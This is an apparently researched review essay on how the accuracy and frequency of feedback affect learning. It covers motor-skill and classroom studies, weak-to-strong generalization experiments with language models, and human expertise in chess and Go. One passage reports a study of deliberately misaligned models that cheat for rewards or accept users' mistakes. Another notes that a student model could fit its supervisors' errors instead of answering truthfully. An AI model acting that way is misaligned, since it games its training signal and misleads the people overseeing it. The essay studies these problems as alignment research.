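Researchers who study movement call information about the outcome of an attempt "knowledge of results". In a 1932 experiment, Trowbridge and Cason had blindfolded people try to draw three-inch lines. Some heard how far off each line was, others heard only "right" or "wrong", and others heard a nonsense syllable or nothing. People who heard the exact error became the most accurate, followed by those who heard "right" or "wrong". When there is only one length to adjust, a learner who knows the exact error knows what to change and by how much.

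Beginners can't always use exact feedback. In 1986, Magill and Wood reported on learners who had to move an arm through a pattern of six segments, each with its own target time. Some were told only whether they had been too fast or too slow, while others were given the error in numbers. The two groups did equally well for the first 60 attempts, after which the group given numbers did better. This may be because beginners' movements vary too much for small corrections to help. If a beginner's timing varies by 200 milliseconds from one attempt to the next, learning that the last attempt was 30 milliseconds late is of little use. The same correction becomes valuable once the variation has shrunk to 20 milliseconds.

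Learning some skills also requires feedback about what to change. A golfer who learns that her ball landed 4.2 metres left of the hole still doesn't know whether to change her grip, stance or swing. A more precise measurement wouldn't help, but a rough remark about her wrists might. Grading the individual steps of a language model's work addresses the same problem.

### How often learners should get feedback

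According to the guidance hypothesis, feedback after every attempt can make learners dependent on it. They follow each correction, stop attending to how their movements feel, and do worse once the feedback is gone. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) describe a pattern in which less frequent feedback generally lowers performance during practice but improves what people retain.

Winstein and Schmidt published one of the best-known supporting experiments in 1990. Some learners received results after every attempt, while others received them after half of their attempts, often at first and more rarely later. The groups did about equally well during practice, but those with less feedback did better on a later test without feedback. Marschall and colleagues call the best feedback frequency controversial. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that feedback is harmful in itself, since learners who can't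 yet tell a good attempt from a bad one have to rely on it.

Dependence also makes wrong feedback more dangerous. The learners who followed false timing results could have noticed the error, but only if they had kept comparing the results with the lights they saw. Experiments that measure accuracy only while the feedback continues would miss both problems, because learners can look highly accurate as long as someone is correcting them.

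### Evidence from schools

The experiments so far took place in laboratories or online, mostly with adults who practised for a few hours or less. In schools, feedback also affects how hard pupils work and whether they believe they can improve. Yang and colleagues describe an early experiment by Hurlock in which some children received praise after every arithmetic task and others received harsh criticism, whatever their results. The praised children kept improving, while criticism worked equally well at first but then lost its effect. Neither the praise nor the criticism contained information about the sums, so accuracy can't explain the difference.

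The best-known review of feedback, by Kluger and DeNisi (1996), covers workplaces and laboratories as well as schools. It combined 607 measured effects and found an average improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move an average learner to about the 66th percentile of those without feedback. But over a third of the effects were negative. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback helps less, and can do harm, when it draws attention away from the task and towards the person. On their account, even accurate feedback can lower performance, for example when a teacher correctly tells a pupil that she is cleverer than her classmates.

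A 2020 review of 435 studies by Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie found that feedback to students had an average effect of 0.48 standard deviations, but the effect depended heavily on how much information the feedback contained. The average was 0.99 for feedback that told students about the task, their method and how to manage their own work, compared with 0.46 for simple correction and 0.24 for rewards and punishments. This is the strongest evidence from education that detail matters, although it comes from comparing different studies. Teachers who give rich feedback may also teach better in other ways, and studies of rich feedback may use tests that match the feedback more closely.

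Few school studies measure how often teachers' feedback is wrong, but several measure how well teachers know their subject, which should be related. Metzler and Woessmann (2012) compared the same Peruvian pupils, taught by the same teacher, across two subjects. An increase of one standard deviation in a teacher's subject knowledge raised pupils' results by about 9% of a standard deviation in mathematics and had little or no effect in reading. The comparison rules out many differences between schools and pupils as causes. But teachers who know a subject better also explain it better and choose better exercises, so the effect of more accurate marking alone is probably smaller.

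Sadler and colleagues (2013) gave the same science questions to 181 teachers and their 9,556 students. On questions where many students chose the same wrong answer, classes learned much more from teachers who knew the right answer and could predict the wrong one than from teachers who knew only the right answer. On questions without a common wrong answer, knowing the right answer was enough. To correct learners well, teachers seem to need to know the learners' errors as well as the subject, at least when those errors follow a pattern.

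Bastani and colleagues tested frequent but fallible help from a chatbot in a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. An ordinary chat version, which answered correctly only about half the time, raised practice scores by 48%. When the students later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Another version had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers. It raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly lower exam scores.

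We can't tell from the trial how much of the damage came from wrong answers, because the two versions differed both in accuracy and in how readily they gave answers away. Bastani and colleagues think that students used the ordinary version as a crutch, which is what the guidance hypothesis would predict. The large gain during practice supports this explanation, since constant errors would have lowered those scores too. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a trial in which both chatbots give hints in the same way but only one makes mistakes.

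## How a model can outperform the people or models that trained it

If 101 independent judges each get a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. But if they are all wrong about the same 40% of questions, the majority does no better than a single judge.

Most groups fall between these extremes. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, but a common misconception reduces this to 20% on the fifth. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every misleading one wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more judges won't change that.

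A model that learns from many people can combine their judgments in a similar way, even if nobody holds a vote.

### Chess models that beat their players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess games from 2023 on the website Lichess. They trained three models with 50 million weights each to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The models saw the moves and the result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

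Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its difficulty levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicted for that move. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move.

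At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation alone can't produce this improvement. Suppose three players find the best move in a position 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. A perfect imitator plays each move as often as the players do on average, so it finds the best move 50% of the time. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so the imitator can't outperform the best player, even with unlimited data. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. Imitation might do better if the players most skilled in a type of position also supplied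 most of the moves for it.

A model that imitates chess players can outperform them by always choosing the most likely move. For example, a model might learn from three specialists, one each for openings, middle games and endings. Each always finds the best move in their own phase and picks at random from ten legal moves in the other two. If the phases are equally common, each specialist finds the best move 40% of the time. In any position, the best move gets 40% of the specialists' combined choices, and each of the other nine gets about 7%. A model that always picks the most likely move is therefore right every time. A network can learn to recognize digits from mostly random labels for the same reason.

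Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature raised this chance by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The likely explanation is that weak players make serious mistakes at critical moments, but different players make different ones.

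Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to surpass the players it learned from because their errors were too similar. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 varied their moves less than those rated up to 1300, who varied theirs less than those rated up to 1000. A 1000-rated player may be like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, while 1500-rated players may share gaps in understanding that voting can't correct.

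The evidence for this explanation is thin, because there were only three groups and better players' moves also vary less when more of those players find the best move. A small model that isn't given the board position may be unable to play much above a rating of 1500, whatever games it learns from. That would explain why the other two models stopped at about the same level.

### When a weak model teaches a strong one

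In 2023, OpenAI researchers proposed studying weak-to-strong generalization, a model's improvement on its weaker supervisor, as a stand-in for a future problem in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. Their experiment had three steps:

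1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling.

They measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 50%. A student that matches its supervisor has recovered 0%.

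The supervisors were as small as GPT-2 and the largest student was GPT-4. Results differed greatly between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests with yes-or-no answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% when the models were close in size | Using a chain of increasingly large models |
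| Predicting which ChatGPT response people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the conversations without their ratings |

The most successful method on the language tests added a confidence term, like the one Mallen and Belrose later tried, that strengthened the student's own answers even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. But greater confidence is useful only when the student is usually right, and the method made results worse on some datasets, including ones where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

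Results were worst for predicting human preferences, which is the task of a reward model. In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap when trained by the same supervisor. Burns and colleagues therefore concluded that ordinary human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models without new methods. They measured how accurately the reward models predicted preferences, but did not test what happens when another model learns to exploit the reward models' errors.

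### Why the student doesn't copy every error

Burns and colleagues think a large pretrained model already has a good internal representation of many tasks, so the supervisor's labels only need to show it which task to do. A few labelled film reviews in a prompt can work the same way.

The students did copy some errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have agreed with some wrong labels. They began to overfit to the supervisors' mistakes before finishing one pass through the data, and stopping training at the best point improved their accuracy considerably. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors than smaller ones did, although larger models should be able to memorise arbitrary labels more easily.

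Even without pre-training, a student can learn things its teacher doesn't know. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simple version of this in which each picture contains an easy clue, a hard clue or both. Suppose the teacher can recognise a dog only by its face. It correctly labels pictures that show both a face and a tail, and from these a stronger student can learn what tails look like. The student can then recognise a dog from its tail alone, when the teacher would have to guess. With enough data, the student in their model became almost perfect early in training, but it fell back to nearly the teacher's level when it continued training until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones.

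Another explanation is that the student can reproduce only part of the teacher's error. In the simplest case, with squared errors and a student that could represent the true rule exactly, the student inherits only that part. If the teacher's squared error is 10 and the student can reproduce 6 of it, the student's error is 6. The reduction of 4 equals the student's misfit, which is the squared difference between its answers and the teacher's, so a student can improve on its teacher only if it doesn't fully match the teacher's labels. Oh and colleagues credit this connection between improvement and misfit to Charikar and colleagues (2024).

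But a large network can eventually fit almost any labels, so something has to prevent it from copying the errors. One possibility is to stop training early, and another is to limit the number of labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studied the second using a student and a teacher of equal capacity, both trained to completion. The student outperformed the teacher only when it received an intermediate number of the teacher's labels. With too few, it learned too little, and with too many, it also learned the teacher's errors.

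Random errors average out in large datasets, but a teacher makes the same errors in every new set of labels, so more labels help the student copy them. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar pattern in language models. Beyond a certain point, more labels from a weaker teacher nearly eliminated the student's advantage over the teacher, even when the student was much larger.

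### The square of the teacher's error

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that a student can outperform its teacher solely because it is larger. They used two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. They also proved a limit on how much the student can improve.

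*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives formulas for the errors of random feature networks. The teacher network learns as well as it can from unlimited correct data, so it makes errors only because it has too few neurons. The student has unlimited neurons but is trained only on the teacher's answers. It learns broad patterns before fine details, so if the true rule is a broad pattern, the student can learn it before it copies the teacher's errors, which are spread over many finer patterns.

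The student's error has two parts. The part of the true rule that it hasn't learned shrinks during training, while the teacher's accidental errors that it has copied accumulate. The best time to stop is somewhere between the start, when it knows nothing, and the point at which it has become a copy of the teacher. Oliveira and Paquette prove that, wherever it stops,

student error ≥ (teacher error)²

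Errors are scaled so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. For some simple target rules, stopping training at the right time brings the student within a constant factor of this limit. The table omits that factor.

| Teacher's error | Student's lowest possible error | Share of the teacher's error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% |

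The student's error can fall to 0.0001 only if the teacher's error is 0.01 or lower, so the teacher can be far less accurate than the student. Improving the teacher is still worthwhile, because halving its error cuts the student's lowest possible error to a quarter. A poor teacher leaves the student little room to do better than the teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.9, the student's can't fall below 0.81.

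These numbers don't apply to people, because the teacher in this model has no bias towards confident or flattering answers, and its errors come only from its limited size. When the true rule combines simple and complex patterns, training may need to stop at a different time for each, so the student may not reach the limit. Someone who has only the teacher's labels also has no obvious way to tell when the student is at its best.

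*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies a related model and divides the teacher's errors into variance, which would change if the teacher had trained on different data, and bias, which would remain. According to the paper, if variance dominates and the teacher isn't optimally tuned, the student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as the amount of data grows. If bias dominates, this is possible only in some cases. If the teacher is optimally tuned, the student can't improve on the teacher's rate. Oliveira and Paquette's teacher was well trained but too small, which probably explains why its student could still improve so much. In both models, the student seems to correct errors that a better-designed teacher could have avoided.

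### Choosing labels and teachers

A student model may do better if it learns only from its teacher's more reliable labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each of the teacher's answers was right. They trained students on the answers that this network scored highest. For comparison, they trained other students on the same number of either randomly chosen teacher answers or correct answers.

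The table shows results for a Qwen3 student with 14 billion weights, whose teacher had 0.6 billion, and an OLMo2 student with 13 billion weights, whose teacher had 1 billion.

| | Qwen3, general knowledge | Qwen3, chess puzzles | OLMo2, chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 6.9% | 28.5% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Student trained on random teacher answers | 86.0% | 38.1% | 38.3% |
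| Student trained on trusted teacher answers | 87.1% | 44.1% | 41.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 87.0% | 39.9% | 54.5% |

The general-knowledge student was already far better than its teacher, so it is not surprising that it stayed ahead. The chess result is more striking, because the student solved 38% of puzzles when its teacher solved only 7%, even without filtering. The student may have learned a good deal of chess in pre-training and needed only to learn the answer format. Or the teacher's wrong moves may have varied so much that the right ones formed the clearest pattern, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. The results don't show which explanation is right.

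The Qwen3 chess student scored higher when trained on the teacher's filtered answers than on the official ones, mostly because of which puzzles the filter kept, so the result doesn't show that errors are useful. About 95% of the filtered answers matched the official ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but used the official answers, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the advantage, because the student scored only 35.9% when trained on an equally easy set of randomly chosen puzzles. Some of the teacher's supposedly wrong moves were also better than the official answer, according to Stockfish.

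A chain of students worked even better. Each student in the Qwen3 family became the teacher of the next larger one, with filtering at every step, and the final student solved 48.2% of the puzzles. But the OLMo2 student remained well below the level it reached when trained on correct answers. Training the filter also requires correct labels. These can come from a different dataset, but the filter became less reliable when the new task had a different format.

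Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found a case where a stronger teacher produced a slightly worse student. A student with 8 billion weights scored 27.9% on competition mathematics after learning from filtered answers by a model that scored 10.9% on its own, and 27.4% after learning from a model that scored 18.9%. The half-point difference could easily be chance, and the students trained on correct answers for these two comparisons also differed by 0.3 points, but the stronger teacher brought no visible benefit. Oh and colleagues cite theoretical work by Ildiz and colleagues (2024) in which a weak model can be the better teacher.

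Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain that a student model can outperform its supervisor when it can't reproduce all of the supervisor's errors. Suppose supervisor A has a squared error of 10, of which the student can reproduce only 1, and supervisor B has a squared error of 4, all of which the student can reproduce. If the student could otherwise learn the task perfectly, its error would be 1 after learning from A and 4 after learning from B. An expert who makes many complicated mistakes could therefore be a better teacher than a more accurate one who consistently follows a simple wrong rule.

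In Li and Cai's example, two groups of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but their students have errors of 3 and 6. This could happen if each group's error consisted of a part of 4 and a part of 1, and each student had an unavoidable error of 2. A student that inherited only the smaller part would have a total error of 3, and one that inherited only the larger part would have a total error of 6, which is worse than its supervisors' 5.

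Li and Cai prove that, leaving aside the student's unavoidable error, choosing supervisors by accuracy can be arbitrarily worse than choosing them by what the student inherits. Comparing the supervisors' answers on unlabelled examples doesn't show which ones to choose, because the same answers can fit opposite conclusions about whom to trust. A small number of correct labels can settle the choice. With ten supervisors, at most nine quantities remain unknown, however complex the student is. Li and Cai use these labels to choose supervisors, whereas Mallen and Belrose used good labels to train the student directly. The proofs apply only to students whose predictions are a linear function of the labels, so they don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

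### Errors that agreement can't reveal

Every explanation so far depends on the errors differing from the truth in some way. The errors may vary more from person to person, be harder for the student to fit, or take longer to learn. A false belief that everyone shares may differ in none of these ways, and then the student will learn it as easily as the truth.

Training a model to agree with itself has the same weakness. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 models they had trained to misbehave. In one method, the model writes several answers and learns from the one it is most confident in. Another keeps only answers that stay the same when the requested format changes.

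The methods generally made models less likely to cheat for rewards, but more likely to accept a user's mistakes, such as a wrong answer to a sum. This tendency to accept mistakes decreased in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani suggest that agreement removes faults that appear only in some circumstances, but strengthens faults that appear consistently. However, training on the models' own answers without any selection explained much of the reduction in the less consistent faults. The faults were also artificial, so naturally occurring ones may respond differently.

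Human supervision could create a similar problem for weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including people's mistakes, because the models learn from so much human writing. A student could then fit its supervisors' labels perfectly by predicting what they would say instead of answering the question. The students in their experiments had no comparable training in predicting a smaller model's errors, so the results may be too optimistic.

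### Skills the student already had

Burns and colleagues also caution that GPT-4 had probably seen material similar to many of the test questions in pre-training. A weak supervisor can bring out such knowledge without having it. A superhuman skill may not appear in any human text, so it could be harder to bring out.

They tried to test this with images, using an older image classifier, AlexNet, to supervise simple classifiers built on DINO, a model that had learned from pictures without human labels. The students recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the performance gap, which shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers before. But DINO had already learned features that separate the kinds of object in the test, so the students still only had to learn from the labels how to use those features.

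The chess models had no earlier training, but they learned from a very large number of human games. Zhang and colleagues say their results show only that a model can remove errors, and provide no evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. If no player considers the best move, a model that only combines the players' choices won't find it, although one that trains against the exact rules of the game might.

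## How human experts improve beyond their teachers

The world typing champion of 1904 typed 82 words a minute, and the champion of 1923 typed 147, so nobody could have taught the later champion by example. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993) gives similar cases from other fields. Two of the greatest violinists of Tchaikovsky's day refused to play his violin concerto because they thought it unplayable, but it is now standard repertoire for elite violinists.

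Typists can improve without a better typist to teach them because a clock and a count of mistakes show their progress. A violinist has no such measure, but her teacher may hear faults in her playing even if he couldn't play the passage any better himself. Recognising a good solution can be easier than finding one. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), note that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other chess grandmasters missed, yet weaker players could see that the two champions were right once someone explained the idea. A teacher's feedback can therefore stay useful after the pupil has become more skilled than the teacher.

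### Practice with immediate feedback

Ericsson and colleagues used the term "deliberate practice" for activities designed to improve performance, typically exercises that a teacher sets for a pupil to do alone between lessons. The learner must be trying to improve, the task must suit what she already knows, and she needs many repetitions with immediate, informative feedback. Without adequate feedback, they argue, even highly motivated people hardly improve.

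Ordinary work seldom offers these conditions. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may get 5 to 15 pitches, of which only one or two test a particular weakness. In three hours with a practice pitcher, he gets several hundred chances and can work on that weakness. Weak incentives, as well as limited feedback, can hold experienced people back. Ericsson and colleagues also describe typesetters with about ten years' experience who improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks in response to a bonus scheme.

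*Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) explains how a musician gets feedback when she practises alone. She imagines how the piece should sound, plays it, listens for differences and tries again. Her weekly lesson corrects her playing and trains her to hear differences she had missed. Beginners can't yet do this. Video recordings showed that children aged 7 to 9 didn't recognise their mistakes and just played a piece through a few times, with almost no improvement.

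A trained ear lets a musician keep improving without a better player to correct her. Ericsson and colleagues describe a final phase in which eminent performers go beyond their teachers' knowledge and contribute something new. But if a musician imagines the wrong sound, she will hear no difference between it and what she plays, and more practice will only make the error more consistent.

### The dispute over hours of practice

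The most accomplished young musicians at a leading music academy reported having practised alone for an average of about 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands more than the less accomplished groups. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in practice largely explain differences in final performance. But the academy had already selected its students for ability, so the comparison can't show how much the same practice would help other people. Better musicians may also have practised more because they were succeeding.

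Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, tested the claim by combining earlier studies. According to Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, their analysis covered 157 results and over 11,000 people. Practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. The figure for games corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which psychologists count as large, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

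Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible*, describe a chess club in Buenos Aires where members who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice beforehand. Ericsson and Harwell reply that some players probably spent long periods playing casually, so their totals overstate the serious practice they needed. Even when they count only solitary practice, the range is 1,612 to 14,196 hours, nearly a ninefold difference.

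Ericsson and Harwell also object that the 2014 analysis counted nurses' hours in lectures, team training, and the hours athletes spent watching their sport on television as practice. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only studies of individual practice that met their criteria, the share of variation explained rose from 14% overall to 29%, and to 61% after they corrected for unreliable measurements.

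That correction depends heavily on how reliable recalled practice is assumed to be. People remember their past practice poorly, and random errors in the recorded hours weaken the correlation with performance. Researchers can estimate the true share by dividing the observed share by the reliability of the measurements, a number between 0 and 1. Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.6 for recalled practice. Hambrick and colleagues had used 0.8 in an earlier analysis, which would reduce the 61% to about 46%.

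Ericsson's changing definition of deliberate practice also makes his theory hard to test. Hambrick and colleagues show that he sometimes required a teacher to design the practice and sometimes allowed performers to design it themselves. He counted team practice in 2006 but excluded it in 2019. A stricter definition may still be reasonable. Ericsson (2016) points out that Macnamara's analysis of sports left out two estimates in which coach-led individual training correlated at 0.87 and 0.92 with athletes' level of performance. However, better athletes also attract more coaching.

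Both sides count hours of practice but don't measure how often the feedback was right or how much the learner could learn from it, which is their main limitation for the question of feedback. Hours alone aren't enough. Ericsson and Harwell describe older expert pianists who had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours but performed no better than young experts who had averaged 17,927. Much of the older pianists' practice after they left the academy served only to maintain their skill, though ageing may also have held them back.

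### When experience leads to reliable judgment

Ericsson reports in *Deliberate Practice and Acquisition of Expert Performance* that length of experience is only weakly related to performance in many professions. Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Klein, who studied firefighters and other skilled decision-makers, tried to work out when experience does help.

They agreed that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The environment must contain signs that regularly go with particular outcomes, and people must have enough practice, with quick and unambiguous feedback, to learn those signs. Experienced nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they were using. Some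 of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses had apparently learned more from outcomes than anyone could have taught them.

Stock traders face a less regular environment. If public information reliably predicted a share's future price, traders would already have traded on it and the price would have changed. Feedback can also be missing for one kind of decision. A college admissions officer sees how accepted students perform but never learns how rejected applicants would have done.

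Even perfectly recorded outcomes can mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, found expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots, astronomers and accountants, among others. It also found that experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The two groups differ in many ways besides feedback, including who enters each profession. Comparing tasks within one profession removes some of those differences. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable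 but much worse at detecting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rainfall better than hail. They can see clearly each day whether their temperature forecasts were right, whereas hail is rare, though it may also be harder to predict from the available signs.

In 136 studies comparing statistical formulas with human judges, mostly in psychology and medicine, the formulas were more accurate in 63, about equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. Experienced clinicians can be less accurate than a formula and still more accurate than beginners, so these results don't prove that the judges had learned nothing.

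Experts make errors partly because they are inconsistent. In a 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments, without using the correct diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula captured the clinician's usual way of weighing the evidence but left out the random variation from case to case. The chess models that outperformed the players they learned from benefited in a similar way from leaving out the players' errors.

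Feedback also has to change what people do. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he still felt confident about each new candidate. The statistics were accurate, but they didn't show him which signs to use, and there may have been no useful ones.

### Learning from noisy outcomes

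A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance is neither right nor wrong if the day stays dry. One outcome says little about the quality of a forecast, but the errors are random, and no judge's preferences affect them. Scoring rules use this property. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster states q, the average penalty is

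(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when the forecaster states the true probability, and the second is unavoidable. So over enough questions, the score rewards accuracy even though every outcome is noisy.

Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 90%. Their average penalties are 0.21 and 0.25, so the first is better. But the overconfident forecaster scores better on the 70% of questions where the event happens. It takes about 84 independent questions before the better forecaster's expected lead is twice as large as its typical chance variation. Someone who forecasts rain every day gets 84 results in less than three months, while someone who makes occasional ten-year forecasts may not get that many in a career.

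Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to predict. If so, faster feedback wouldn't help. But experts could also fail to outdo novices because results arrive too slowly to learn from, and Tetlock's comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

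Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran tournaments in which most questions had answers within a year, and the best forecasters tended to stay ahead from one year to the next. This shows that some political forecasting is a skill, at least over short periods. But scores alone may not have taught the skill, because the organisers also placed the best forecasters together in teams, and those forecasters may have been unusually able from the start.

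### Chess computers as training partners

A chess player can learn from results too, but a win or loss doesn't show which move caused it. If one opening move gives a 50% chance of winning and another gives 45%, a player would need to try each in about 800 games before the expected gap in win rates was twice the typical variation from chance. A strong program can estimate the difference immediately and repeat the analysis for every move in a game.

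The first home chess computers were far weaker than today's programs. They spread quickly in Western countries after 1977 but remained largely unavailable in the Soviet Union. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine, attributes the Soviet scarcity to a shortage of microchips. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used this difference in access to estimate how the machines affected human players. In their data, which covered over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, players with access to chess computers improved.

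Gaessler and Piezunka argue that the computers helped by replacing scarce human training partners. Players could practice more against an opponent that was always available, and see how it answered a doubtful move. Copying the computers' moves probably doesn't explain most of the gain, since strong players could learn little about the best moves from machines of the 1970s and 1980s. An earlier account of the research, ERIM's *Where AI Is A Game Changer*, reports that players with access to the computers also used more varied moves and tried new strategies in important games. They may have felt safer experimenting at home first.

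The machines were an imperfect substitute because they didn't make the same mistakes as people, so players who trained with them had less chance to learn to exploit human mistakes. The study supports the value of more practice with quick feedback, but it doesn't test feedback from a superhuman judge. The comparison between countries is also limited because Soviet and Western chess differed in training and funding as well as in access to computers.

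### Professional Go after AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. It had improved partly by playing against itself. Go professionals soon had access to similar programs that were stronger than any human teacher.

In 2023, Shin and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new moves.

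However, a move can be new to the record without being the player's own idea, as when a professional copies an unusual move from a program at home and is the first to play it in a tournament. The measure of quality has a similar problem, because it counts any move that matches the program's choice as perfect, whether the player understood it or memorised it.

The timing of the improvement gives some evidence about its cause. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) finds signs of better human decisions only when people could see the reasoning behind a program's moves as well as the moves themselves. Professionals could already copy new moves from published games. Later tools also showed them which continuations a program had considered and how it rated each one, so they could check their own ideas. This favours feedback as an explanation, but not decisively, because the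 same tools let players look up a recommended move for almost any position and memorise far more moves.

Other researchers compared professionals' moves before and after the release of an AI-powered Go program. Players at every level improved, but weaker players improved more. Weaker players have more mistakes to correct, which could explain the difference whether they learned from feedback or by copying. Younger players also improved more, perhaps because they were quicker to adopt the new tools. The improvement was largest early in the game, where moves are easiest to prepare and memorise. To separate copying from understanding, researchers would need to test players on positions they couldn't have studied with a program.

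These results come from a small, highly selected group of people who had already devoted much of their lives to the game. They also depend on having a clear test of the program's skill, which few professions have. Anyone can check whether a Go program is stronger than a human by having them play each other, so professionals had good reason to trust it over their teachers. There is no such contest for a program that gives confident advice on psychiatry or long-term politics, and people who adopted its mistakes could seem to improve if the same program graded them.

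## Whether the need for accurate feedback grows at and beyond human level

A teacher who gets 5% of her marks wrong can easily tell a pupil who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time. It is harder to see how her marks could distinguish between pupils who are right 99% and 99.5% of the time, or help either improve.

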